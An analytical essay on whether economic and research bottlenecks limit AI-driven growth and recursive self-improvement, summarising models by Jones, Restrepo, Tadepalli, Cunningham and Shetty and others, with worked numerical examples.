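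Jones and Tonetti also calculate how much unlimited machine output would add today. Software accounts for about 2 percent of American output, so unlimited software would raise output by only about 2 percent if σ is 0.5. Unlimited machine labour in the work that now earns half of all wages, or about a third of output, would raise output by less than a fifth if σ is 0.3. This calculation assumes that the replaced workers stay idle. If they could all do the remaining human work equally well, the gain would be about 48 percent. Retraining and moving workers might therefore matter more in the short run than further improvements to the machines.

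Jones and Tonetti simulate future growth with a model in which new ideas improve machines, and machines take over research as well as production. In one simulation, machines keep improving as fast as they have in American business as a whole. Growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than they would be with constant growth. In the other simulation, all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry. Growth then passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Incomes become infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential task always needs a person.

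Even in the slow simulation, growth eventually approaches about 19 percent a year if the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it, although this takes far longer than a century. That figure depends on a measure of how strongly growth feeds on itself, which is 0.95 in this simulation. At 0.9 the long-run rate would be 9 percent, and at 1 or more growth would accelerate without limit. The model is therefore better evidence that bottlenecks can delay an acceleration for decades than that they would prevent one.

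In *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a response to a talk by Jones, Bayesian Investor predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, expecting automation to come sooner than Jones assumes. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces most of the disagreement between economists and people in the AI industry to these bottlenecks. In the past, engineers usually had to design a separate machine for each task. A program that could learn most jobs from instructions and examples might take over many tasks within a few years, which would make a rate measured since 1950 a poor guide. But if such a program still failed at a few essential tasks, growth would slow again.

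In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) notes that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert. He argues that growth will accelerate only after machines take over the vast majority of weak links. Harm may come sooner, because an attacker who uses AI needs to break only one essential link, such as the financial system.

### Looking for an acceleration in the data

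Nordhaus (2015) looked for early signs that machines were overcoming such limits. In the abstract of *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, he says the key question is how easily information can replace conventional inputs. According to Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model*, one of his simulations sets the elasticity of substitution between labour and information capital at 1.25 and makes capital 10 percent more productive each year. In this simulation, capital's share of income slowly rises and growth speeds up, although the pace of invention never changes.

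Nordhaus checked six predictions about how the economy would change as a singularity approached, and the data contradicted four of them. For example, productivity growth should have been rising, but it was falling. Another prediction was that capital's share of income would rise towards 100 percent. He concluded that a singularity was not near. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum summary of his paper, takes this to mean not before 2100.

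The tests are good evidence against a gradual acceleration that had already begun, but they would probably miss one that begins only when machines take over the last essential tasks. In Jones and Tonetti's slow simulation, the growth rate is almost the same for 75 years whether or not the economy will eventually automate everything.

### When scarce work becomes expensive

Bottlenecks also give firms a reason to remove them. If output keeps rising while people can do only a fixed amount of some essential task, the price of that task rises too. Suppose machines could do the last human tasks, but only at 1,000 times what a person used to earn. With σ at 0.5 and unlimited copies, pay for the remaining human work would pass that level once machines did about 97 percent of all tasks, and firms would then switch to the machines.

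Restrepo defines work as a bottleneck if output can grow without limit only when the amount of that work, or the value of one more unit of it, also grows without limit. Producing energy, delivering goods and advancing science are likely examples. Other work is supplementary if the economy can keep growing while the amount of that work stays fixed and its price stays within bounds. Restrepo suggests that crafts, hospitality and much of design may be supplementary.

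He assumes that machines can do any work with a finite amount of computation, and that total computation grows without limit. Machines will therefore eventually do all bottleneck work, because if people alone did some of it, its price would eventually exceed the cost of the computation needed to do it. People may keep some supplementary work, but only because it is worth too little to justify the computation. Output then grows as fast as computing power. If machines also do research, output grows at that rate multiplied by 1 + 1/β, where β is the idea-difficulty parameter. With computing power growing by 20 percent a year and β equal to 3, output would grow by about 27 percent a year.

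This is the best answer to the ceiling formula, because full automation sets the human share of tasks to zero, which removes the ceiling. But it gives little indication of when that will happen. A high price gives engineers a reason to try to automate a task, but Restrepo assumes that they will succeed and takes the growth of computing power as given.

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, raise the possibility that machines will be able to do a task long before it pays to use them. They cite a study of tasks that computer vision can already do, which estimates that people would remain cheaper for some of them for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. But Emberson and Roodman estimate that the cost of a given benchmark score has recently fallen 13-fold a year. At that pace, a cost gap that would take 20 years to close with yearly halving would close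 in about five and a half years. This comparison applies only where most of the cost is computation, because the costs of equipment and of fitting a system to a particular workplace may fall much more slowly.

### Physical work

Physical work is the most obvious candidate for a lasting bottleneck. Aghion and colleagues consider a machine that improves its own intelligence without limit but whose physical abilities stay the same. If production needs physical work, the direct effect on output may be modest. The effect could still be very large if the laws of nature allowed physical work to become much more productive and the machine discovered how.

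In *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, Bara (2025) changes Restrepo's model to allow for this difference. Moravec's paradox is that tasks people find easy, such as handling objects, often take machines far more computation than tasks people find hard, such as mathematics. Bara assumes that some essential physical work would take machines infinite computation, or more than the world will ever have. People then keep doing that work, and labour's share of income no longer falls to zero.

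Bara's main result, however, doesn't imply a ceiling on output. He combines mental and physical work with σ equal to 1. If each has half the weight and computing power grows by about 22 percent a year, output grows by about 10 percent a year, even if no machine ever does physical work and people never get better at it. With σ at 0.5, output would stop growing at four times its human-only level if machines could do only half the tasks. Whether physical work slows growth or ends it therefore depends on how far other work can make up for it, which we can't infer from the paradox.

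In Bara's numerical example, physical work takes ten million times as much computation as mental work. Machines take over mental work after about 12 years and physical work after about 92. Labour's share of income is about half between those two dates and zero afterwards, so a finite computing requirement only delays Restrepo's result.

The dates are not reliable. If computing power grew 3.3-fold a year, as it recently has, the example would give about 15 years for physical work instead of 92. Its starting point of 10^22 operations a year also looks far too low, since OpenAI's chips alone performed about 10^25 a day in 2025. Computation may not even be the main obstacle, because robots also need durable hands, sensors and safe ways to practise, which better chips don't directly supply.

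### Preferences, laws, land and time

People may also want some work done by a person even when a machine could do it. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, whose effort and achievement spectators pay to see. Restrepo thinks enough computation could make up for most such preferences. He suggests that few parents would refuse a much better diagnosis for a sick child because it lacked a human touch. His argument seems harder to apply to sport, since a faster robot would not be a better sprinter in the sense fans care about.

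Measured growth slows if customers spend a large share of their income on services they prefer people to perform, as in Hanson's variant in which people keep an exponent of 0.05. Thompson and colleagues show that growth can still continue without limit if other goods are good enough substitutes for these services. This preference also doesn't limit what machines can do. A country might spend most of its income on human musicians and teachers while digital workers made all its scientific discoveries.

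Laws can reserve work for people too. Suppose a doctor must approve every prescription, and each approval takes a minute. One doctor can then approve at most 480 in an eight-hour day, however many digital workers prepare them. A legislature could remove this limit in a single vote, without any new technology. But as the work becomes scarcer and better paid, the people who do it have more reason to defend the rule, even as others have more reason to try to automate the work.

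Land, minerals and energy can limit output even if machines do all the work. Thompson and colleagues point out that Restrepo's results require AI to replace these inputs as well as labour. Restrepo replies that AI would also help expand their supply. It could find new deposits or develop substitutes, but some limits would remain. Computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, while power plants have improved only modestly, and thermodynamics limits how efficient they can become. People or machines can still build more power plants, so this limit need not restrict total output until sites, fuel or sunlight run short.

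Some research also depends on events that more workers can't speed up. Doctors who want to know whether a treatment still works after five years have to observe patients for five years. Digital workers could design the trial in an afternoon and run a thousand others alongside it. They might also find an early sign in the blood that predicts the result, but nobody could be sure the sign was reliable until someone had checked it against patients followed for the full five years.

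## Whether many copies amount to greater ability

Step 4 of the argument from copying is the claim that enough digital workers, running fast enough, would soon do what humanity cannot. If nothing outside the computers held them back, such as a shortage of chips, legal restrictions, or experiments that take five years, the claim would depend on what many equally able minds can do that one of them can't.

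### Counting researchers as one quantity

In Jones's research equation, the number of researchers, L, is a single quantity, so a researcher who produces twice as much as another counts as two. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, argues that if the equation is right, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If Radford is worth 1,000 students, 1,001 would be enough. A duplication parameter below 1 at most raises the number required. Tadepalli finds this implication implausible, and the same doubt applies to a million copies of a mediocre digital researcher.

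For some work, total output is the number of workers multiplied by what each one does. A thousand clerks who each answer 50 letters a day answer 50,000. But adding workers doesn't help with a problem that requires more knowledge than any of them has. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2023), the economists Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs assume that people solve a problem only if their knowledge exceeds its difficulty. If problems are spread evenly in difficulty from 0 to 100, and a program can solve any problem below 60, one copy solves 60 percent of the problems it meets. A million copies can attempt a million times as many problems, but they still solve only 60 percent of them. Hiring a thousand more people might bring in someone who can solve the harder ones, but running a thousand more copies would not, because every copy has the same limit.

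Few real problems have such a sharp threshold. A worker who usually fails at a task may occasionally succeed, and in that case having many copies of that worker helps a great deal.

### Many attempts at one problem

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Chance of success per attempt | 100 attempts | 500 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
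|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 99% | almost 100% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 5% | 63% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Many copies of a program can make a rare success nearly certain, but they can't solve a problem on which the program has no chance. An average score may not show which kind of problem a program faces. A program that solves 1 percent of the problems on a test might have a 1 percent chance on every problem, or it might always solve one problem in a hundred and never solve the others. With 500 attempts at each of 100 problems, it would solve about 99 in the first case and one in the second.

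Someone also has to recognise the successful attempt. Suppose a program is right 1 percent of the time, and a test accepts every right answer but also 1 percent of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, the test accepts 100 right answers and 99 wrong ones. About half of the accepted answers will be wrong however many attempts the program makes. A computer can check a formal proof or measure how fast a program runs, but it is much harder to check whether a new line of research is worth ten years of work.

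Checking intermediate steps helps even more. If a task has ten steps and each attempt at a step succeeds 10 percent of the time, only one complete run in ten billion succeeds. If workers can check each step before starting the next, they need about 100 step attempts on average. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who thinks AI tools have been very bad at finding such intermediate stages. In his experience, they either solve a problem outright or fail. He was discussing Paul Erdős's open problems. Mathematicians had by then solved fifty-odd of them with AI assistance, and about six hundred remained. He thought the next big advance in the models might bring a few more solutions, but that gain would come from better models rather than from more runs of the same ones.

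### Choosing the best of many results

Many tasks have no single right answer, only better or worse results. The owner can then ask many workers and keep the best result. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so about two-thirds fall between 85 and 115. The table shows the best score to expect. The last column assumes that results from copies of one program vary half as much as results from different workers, because the copies share the same knowledge and blind spots.

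| Number of workers | Best result, varied workers | Best result, copies of an average worker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 123 | 112 |
| 100 | 138 | 119 |
| 10,000 | 158 | 129 |
| 1,000,000 | 173 | 136 |

The first nine extra workers add 23 points, while going from 10,000 to a million adds only 15. A million copies do slightly worse than 100 varied workers. An owner could narrow the gap by giving copies different instructions or by using several programs, though this works only if the programs really differ.

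Copying is more useful when the owner copies the best worker. If the worker who scored 138 is a program and did so through skill rather than luck, the owner can replace the other 99 with copies of it, raising the average to 138. No employer of people can do this. A thousand first-year students together may never match Radford, but a thousand copies of an equally good digital researcher would start at his level. Copying can thus raise every worker to the level of the best existing one, but the owner still has to find or train a better one to go further.

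### Work that has to happen in order

Take a project with 100 days of work, ten of them on steps that each need the result of the one before. Ten workers finish it in 19 days and a hundred in about 11. A million workers still need ten days. In general, if a share s of the work can't be divided, N workers speed up a project by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/N),

which never exceeds 1/s. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If a tenth of the work can't be split, the speed-up never exceeds ten.

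Yudkowsky discusses this limit in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), where he describes time as an economic resource that lets events happen one after another. For example, nobody could have invented the jet plane at the same time as the internal combustion engine. He also notes that Intel does not employ twice as many researchers to release new chips twice as fast, which suggests that the company expects its largest gains from discoveries that must follow the current ones. Carl Shulman, who commented on a draft, noted that Intel may also be waiting for discoveries made elsewhere.

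When steps must be done in order, faster workers can shorten the total time but additional workers can't. At 50 times human speed, the figure in AI 2027's forecast, ten days of thinking would take about five hours. The gain is largest in fields such as mathematics, where progress depends mainly on thinking. Yudkowsky writes that astronomers who thought twice as fast would still have to wait for telescope time. He suggests a rough test: if a laboratory shuts at night so that its researchers can sleep, its work must be limited more by their thinking than by its instruments. Since most laboratories do shut at night, he infers that equipment is not the limit in most research. The test is crude because some processes, such as cell growth and sample drying, continue after everyone has gone home.

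### What crowds of people achieve

In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, played a game over the internet against a team of more than 50,000 people. About 5,000 of them voted on a typical move, and four young chess stars coordinated the discussion with the advice of another master. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves, and said he had never put so much effort into anything. According to Yudkowsky, the team played far better than its strongest member could have alone, but it still lost to a single player.

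The game is weaker evidence than it first seems. It is only one game, and Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's public discussions, while the team had no access to his thinking. Still, the crowd played better than its best member, though by much less than its size might suggest.

Yudkowsky believes that science gains very little from additional scientists. As far as he can tell, the world changed no more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, although the later period had far more scientists. Some explanations would apply equally to digital researchers. For example, the remaining problems may be harder, or each discovery may have to wait for an earlier one. Other explanations, such as Max Planck's view that new theories win only when their older opponents die, depend on human habits. Yudkowsky's own guess, which he calls the hero theory, is that once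 a few people fill an organisation's important positions, everyone else stops trying to do anything important. This would explain why a startup of ten people often seems about as inventive as a corporation of ten thousand.

He finds the human explanations more plausible, though he admits that the sociology of science isn't his field. The distinction matters because digital researchers would avoid only the human problems. Past research can't show which kind of explanation is right, because all the researchers were human. The fall in research productivity that Bloom measured fits both kinds.

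### What digital workers have and people lack

The chess team could not give its best player's skill to its other members. A member who had analysed a position for an hour also could not pass that state of mind to a hundred others, have each explore a different continuation, and combine their conclusions. Yudkowsky thinks digital workers could do both. An owner can already copy an agent together with the record of its work so far. Combining what the copies learn is harder, because each then has its own record and usually has to report to the others in text.

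Digital workers also need no schooling or sleep. Someone who studies for 20 years and then works 40 hours a week for 40 years works about a sixth as many hours as a program that runs without a break for the same 60 years. This is useful, but it is equivalent to having about six times as many workers, without making any of them more able.

Better sharing of knowledge might do more. Yudkowsky considers the objection that most of the benefit came when people began to share knowledge at all. Suppose a group's success is proportional to its size multiplied by the share of knowledge that its members pass on. A thousand people who pass on 1 percent would then do better than 100 million who pass on nothing, but a thousand who pass on everything would do far worse than 100 million who pass on 1 percent. In this example, going from 1 percent to perfect sharing is worth only a hundredfold increase in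 numbers. He replies that the printing press seems to have brought larger gains than writing did, although people could already share knowledge before either.

He also argues that digital workers would need to surpass only the people who work on a given problem, not all of humanity. Most people are not scientists, most scientists work on other problems, and all of them spend much of their time on something else. The 7 million digital workers that Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI in 2025 already far outnumber the researchers in most fields, but they could do only some of the research.

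### Hanson against Yudkowsky

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued in a series of blog posts in late 2008 about whether a small team of machines, or even a single one, could improve itself so fast that it left the rest of the world behind. They later published the posts as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool. It makes tools for making better tools, keeps the improvements to itself, and plans to emerge only when it can dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this could work. The closest real example he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart had foreseen in detail how people would use computers decades later, and he had a skilled team working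 on tools that would improve its own work, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed.

Hanson doubts that travelling forward in time to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much. As in *The Age of Em*, he traces progress to "thousands of small insights that usually accumulate from a large community" of people who build and use tools. He says a leader's advantage grows if quality depends on a few crucial choices or if earlier wins make later ones easier, and shrinks if competitors can learn each other's methods, share standards or buy from each other.

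Yudkowsky accepted these conditions and added the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own next round. He thinks this speed, together with the advantage from earlier gains, explains why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not. Better tools did not make the team's members more intelligent.

If Hanson is right that progress comes from thousands of small improvements, many copies can achieve a great deal by dividing that work among them. But a million copies inside one company would lack the users who, in the community he describes, try out the tools in all sorts of real jobs. If Yudkowsky is right, the number of workers matters less than the quality of their minds.

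Yudkowsky's evidence for this comes partly from brains. Human brains are about four times as large as those of chimpanzees. Natural selection can change the size of an organ fairly quickly, so if size were all that mattered, the change from ape to human should have taken much less than five million years. He concludes that most of the difference lies in how the brain works. Brains also kept growing although they use about a fifth of the body's energy, which suggests that the benefits of additional thinking continued to outweigh the energy it required. John von Neumann, whom many of his contemporaries considered the most intelligent person they had met, had a head of roughly ordinary size.

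Yudkowsky uses this evidence against what he calls an intelligence fizzle, in which millions of von Neumanns accomplish only logarithmically more than one. If each tenfold increase in their number added as much as the first von Neumann did, a million of them would do the work of seven. He thinks evolution would have slowed if better minds were that hard to reach. He acknowledges that selection for intelligence may have become stronger over time, which would make better minds look easier to reach than they are.

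The history of brains suggests that much better minds can exist without vastly more hardware, but it gives less support to the argument from copying. Natural selection took millions of years to produce the human brain, and apes never designed it, however many of them there were. Digital researchers would be trying to design better minds, so they should have a higher chance of success, but the history of brains can't show the size of that advantage.

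### When genius is the scarce input

Several economists have built models in which exceptional ability stays scarce while ordinary ability becomes plentiful. In *Digital Abundance and Scarce Genius*, Benzell and Brynjolfsson (2019) add a third input, genius, to the usual labour and capital, and assume that digital technology can't duplicate it. As cheap digital versions of labour and capital multiply, the scarcity of genius increasingly limits growth. If the three inputs are hard enough to substitute for one another, improving digital labour or capital can even lower both wages and interest rates.

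If 100 units of genius replaced the 100 tools in the opening workshop example, with σ still at 0.5, the ceiling on output would still be 200. Benzell and Brynjolfsson offer their model as a way to explain why typical wages and interest rates stagnated or fell for several decades while digital technology advanced. A later version, *Digital Abundance Meets Bottlenecks* (Benzell, Brynjolfsson and Saint-Jacques, 2021), replaces genius with any scarce input that digital technology can't copy, which is safer because genius would stop being scarce as soon as one program had it. Their result describes a world with many copies of ordinary workers, and according to the argument from copying, that world would soon end.

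Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *Genius on Demand*, suppose that programs with genius do arrive, in unlimited supply. They place all questions on a line of length 1, with a single known answer in the middle. Routine workers guess from that answer, so the value of their work falls with distance d from it. They can contribute nothing beyond some distance q. Geniuses work out a new answer, at a cost that rises with the square of the distance. The value of an answer is

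1 − d/q for a routine worker, and 1 − c·d² for a genius,

where c is higher for AI geniuses than for human ones, or at best equal. The table uses q = 0.4, with c at 1 for people and 3 for AI.

| Distance from the known answer | Routine worker | AI genius | Human genius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Before AI arrives, a manager with few geniuses sends them to questions that routine workers can't answer well but that are not yet very hard for a genius, often at the edge of what routine workers can do. Once AI geniuses are abundant, they take over those questions, and human geniuses move to the most distant ones, where their advantage over AI is greatest. Routine workers keep their jobs for a while because organisations are slow to change. In the long run they lose all their jobs if c for AI is no higher than 1/q², which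 is 6.25 in this example. The model assumes that q is below one half, so 1/q² is always above 4. At c = 4, an AI genius's answer to the most distant question is worth nothing, and at higher values of c it is worth less than nothing. Routine workers can therefore keep jobs in the long run only if AI geniuses' answers to the most distant questions have negative value.

The model assigns one worker to each question, so even with an unlimited supply of AI geniuses, the answer to the most distant question is still worth 0.25 in the table. More copies allow the firm to answer more questions without improving any answer. Agrawal and colleagues also assume that each new answer is forgotten once someone has used it. If workers kept the answers, each would become a new point to reason from, bringing distant questions closer. A large population could then reach answers that none of its members could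 reach directly. Human science builds on earlier answers in this way, so the model understates the value of having more workers.

### Many pickers with a limited reach

Cunningham and Shetty, who work at METR, keep track of what earlier workers have already found. They compare possible improvements to an AI system with apples on a tree. People can pick apples at any height, though slowly. Robots, which stand for AI agents, pick fast but reach only the lower branches. The share of apples left on the tree is

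h·e^(−ux − vy) + (1 − h)·e^(−ux),

where h is the share within the robots' reach, x is spending on people and y is spending on robots. The rates at which a unit of spending finds the remaining apples are u for people and v for robots. The first term is the apples on the lower branches, which both can pick, and the second is the apples that only people can reach.

The table shows the share left if robots can reach 40 percent of the apples and find them ten times as fast as people do for the same money, with u = 0.1 and v = 1.

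| Units of spending | People only | Robots only | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 75% | 75% |
| 5 | 61% | 60% | 48% |
| 10 | 37% | 60% | 29% |
| 20 | 14% | 60% | 11% |

At first the robots are far ahead of people, but people catch up after about five units of spending, and from then on extra robots find almost nothing. So one agent can be worth as much as one person, while two agents are worth less than two people. The owner does best by spending the first 1.8 units on robots and the rest on people. The tree is then barer than it would have been without robots, but people pick what remains at the same percentage rate as before. A new generation of agents therefore brings a jump in progress rather than a lasting acceleration.

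The same formula can be used to compare more robots with taller ones. With a budget of ten units, robots that are a hundred times cheaper to run would reduce the share of apples left unpicked from 29 to 22 percent. Robots that cost the same as before but reach 80 percent of the apples would reduce it to 12 percent. In this example, doubling the robots' reach helps more than having a hundred times as many of them. Other numbers could give a different result, but robots can't pick apples above their reach, however cheap they become.

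The model's simplifications favour people. It leaves out AI's help to human researchers, and it assumes that a discovery never opens up new ones, though a person's discovery may bring many easier improvements within the agents' reach. Developers also release new models so often that separate jumps may look like smooth progress.

### What agents have found so far

In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent look for ways to train a small language model faster. It tried about 700 changes in two days. About 20 of them worked, and together they cut the training time needed to match an older model, GPT-2, by about 11 percent. Karpathy had worked on the same program and missed these changes, though he did not consider them groundbreaking. A success rate of about 3 percent was enough because each test took five minutes and gave a clear result, which are nearly ideal conditions for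 repeated sampling.

Cunningham and Shetty collect similar results. Google's AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that keeps and varies its best programs, sped up an important part of Gemini's training software by 23 percent. It also found a better way to schedule work, which freed 0.7 percent of Google's computing power worldwide. Another system, TTT-Discover, improved by more than 15 percent on the best human version of a program used in predicting protein structure. The engineers who set the task said its approach resembled that of the best people, "but executed better".

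These are real advances on work that experts had already optimised, but they are mostly of one kind. According to results from several benchmarks for this sort of work, agents speed programs up without discovering new algorithms. One of the largest gains on the AlgoTune benchmark, a 142-fold speed-up, came from replacing slow Python code with calls to a standard mathematical library.

A public contest allows a direct comparison between AI systems and people. Since May 2024, entrants have cut the time needed to train a model to a fixed level from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes, in 77 successive records. The average record reduced the time by about 4 percent. Two of the contributions from AI systems reduced it by about 1.2 and 0.9 percent. Muon, a new method of adjusting the weights during training that a human entered, reduced it by 21 percent. Developers of much larger models have since adopted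 it. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the AI systems, because Muon dates from October 2024, when there was more left to improve. Many human records also just reused known techniques from other projects.

Cunningham and Shetty estimate from such evidence that an agent in March 2026 could improve a well-studied program by as much as a professional would in about a week, though elsewhere in the same article they say about a month. They describe this as a very loose reading, and either figure would shrink if another agent had already worked on the program. Nearly all of these tasks also have a result that a computer can measure within minutes. Improvements to the initial training of a large model are harder to test, since a change that helps a small model may fail on a big one. Agents may therefore find fewer easy improvements in initial training, the part of AI research that matters most.

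Newer AI models are like taller robots, which can reach higher apples. If the apples are improvements to AI, picking them makes the robots taller still. Suppose each apple adds two centimetres to the robots' reach, and each centimetre just above their reach holds 0.6 apples. Robots that have grown by ten centimetres find six more apples, which make them grow by 12 centimetres, then by 14.4, and so on. If each centimetre held only 0.4 apples, they would grow by ten centimetres, then eight, then 6.4, and never by more than 50 in total. Adding robots changes neither the growth per apple nor the number of apples per centimetre, and even a few robots would eventually pick every apple within reach. Cunningham and Shetty offer this part of their model only as a proof of concept, because nobody has yet measured how many apples are just above the robots' reach.

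## Estimates of the feedback loop in AI research and in the economy

AI developers use their own models more heavily than almost anyone else. If digital researchers are already speeding up the development of better models, the effect should appear first inside these companies. Several economists have tried to estimate how strong the effect is, including whether progress would keep accelerating if the developers stopped hiring people and buying chips.

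### More researchers and more capable ones

Tadepalli built a model that separates the number of digital researchers from what they can do. In the model, AI research consists of many tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between them, σ, is below 1. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is the work AI does on those tasks per unit of computing power, so higher efficiency means more digital researchers on the same chips. The numbers of chips and human researchers stay fixed.

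The table applies his formula, with σ set to 0.5, to a laboratory with 100 human researchers. It gives total research output in units of one person's work.

| Digital researchers | AI can do 50% of tasks | AI can do 90% | AI can do 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 364 | 1,099 | 1,100 |
| 10,000 | 396 | 5,525 | 10,100 |

Adding digital researchers without widening their abilities soon brings output close to a limit set by the tasks left to people. Widening their abilities without adding researchers does no better. With 100 digital researchers, output is 200 whether they can do half the tasks or nearly all of them, because they spread the same hours over more tasks. Output rises a great deal only if digital researchers become both more numerous and able to do more tasks.

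Ideas also get harder to find, so research output has to grow quickly just to keep progress steady. Tadepalli calculates two returns, similar to the return to research r. The efficiency return is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The capability return is the same measure for the maximum research the laboratory could do with unlimited digital researchers. Progress keeps accelerating only if both returns exceed 1. This can happen without AI ever taking over every task, as long as the share left to people shrinks fast enough.

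### Whether both are growing fast enough

Tadepalli combines four published estimates of efficiency growth and gets about 1.33 doublings a year. He measures research effort by the staff of leading AI companies, which has doubled about 1.24 times a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an efficiency return of 1.07.

Capability is harder to estimate, because nobody has a full list of research tasks. Tadepalli starts from METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a 50 percent success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The horizon has doubled about 2.8 times a year since 2023. He attributes 46 percent of that growth, or about 1.3 doublings a year, to better software and the rest to more computing power for training.

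He then uses the lengths of METR's tasks to estimate that each doubling of the horizon lets AI do about 60 percent of the work it could not do before. The share left to people therefore halves about 1.7 times a year. With σ at 0.61, the ceiling on research doubles about 4.3 times a year, about 3.45 times as often as the research staff does.

| | Central estimate | 95 percent interval | Simulations in which it exceeds 1 |
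|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency return | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability return | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Smaller of the two | 1.07 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

The simulations draw the inputs at random from ranges that Tadepalli chose to cover the published evidence. Progress keeps accelerating in 49 percent of the simulations. In another 37 percent, capability grows fast enough but efficiency doesn't. He warns that 49 percent is not the probability of an explosion, because different ranges would give a different figure. The central estimate is also sensitive to the inputs, since lowering the efficiency return by about 6 percent would bring it down to the threshold.

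The capability estimate relies on very few long tasks. Only 15 of the tasks that METR timed took people more than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours. When Tadepalli includes tasks of one to four hours, each doubling of the horizon opens up only about 30 percent of the remaining work, and the capability return falls to roughly 1.4, which is still above 1. But research projects can last for months, and METR's tasks are too short to test whether the same pattern holds for those.

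The evidence on efficiency is even less consistent. One of the four estimates comes from Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older model designs with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but a factor of about 2,700 came from changes that help more in larger training runs. The remaining factor of 2.6 amounts to about 9 percent a year. The efficiency return would be 1.24 if Tadepalli had left this estimate out and given its weight to the two other training estimates, and 0.1 if he had used only the Gundlach estimate.

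If new methods pay off only in ever larger training runs, a feedback loop with a fixed number of chips will soon slow down. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, offer a less discouraging explanation of why methods might depend on scale in this way. Developers knew they would have more chips every year, so they may have looked mainly for methods that suit large training runs. With a fixed number of chips, they would have a reason to look for methods that don't need larger runs.

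In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether progress accelerates, while knowing all the other inputs would remove only 24 percent. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #196*, OpenAI has since published how much its models have improved at predicting text in their initial training and asked other developers to do the same. These figures would help to measure training efficiency if developers also disclosed how much computing power they used to train each model. But the number of digital researchers depends on the cost of running a model, which can fall at a different rate from the cost of training one.

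### Chips for experiments

Tadepalli's model includes the chips that run digital researchers but not the chips they use to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 percent of OpenAI's computing for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. If the number of digital researchers grew tenfold but the number of chips for experiments did not, many of the researchers might have to wait for results.

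How much this matters depends on whether clever researchers can get by with fewer or smaller experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power from how AI companies responded to changes in relative prices. Their baseline model counts all research computing alike and gives an elasticity of 2.58, which means researchers and computing power substitute easily for each other. Their alternative model accounts for the rising cost of experiments at the scale of the best current models and gives −0.10, which is not distinguishable from zero.

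Suppose researchers and computing power count equally in research, and the number of researchers rises a hundredfold while computing power stays the same. Research output would rise about 35-fold with an elasticity of 2.58, and not at all with an elasticity of zero. The same data therefore support either a very powerful loop or none, depending on whether progress needs full-scale experiments. Whitfill and Wu also had to construct measures of research computing and wages from limited data, and they plan controlled experiments to get a better answer.

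Tadepalli's estimate of the efficiency return also falls, from 1.07 to 0.80, if research effort grows at the top of his range, which allows for counting the chips used in experiments as effort. His estimate of the capability return stays well above 1.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. This would be a cheaper test than a controlled experiment. If managers said that doubling their staff alone would hardly help, copying digital researchers would probably hardly help either.

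### What a more capable model adds to research

Cunningham and colleagues measure ability by Epoch AI's capabilities index, rather than by listing research tasks, and ask how much each extra point adds to research. In their data, doubling the efficiency of training raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. Efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so they estimate the return to research at 1, meaning that doubling research effort eventually doubles efficiency. The loop sustains itself if the resulting 4.5 points are enough to double research effort again, which requires each point to increase research effort by about 15 percent.

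They then compare this threshold with Anthropic's experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and may not have made engineers any faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is a gain of 9 percent per point. If the gain had been 15 percent per point, the engineers would have become more than nine times as productive.

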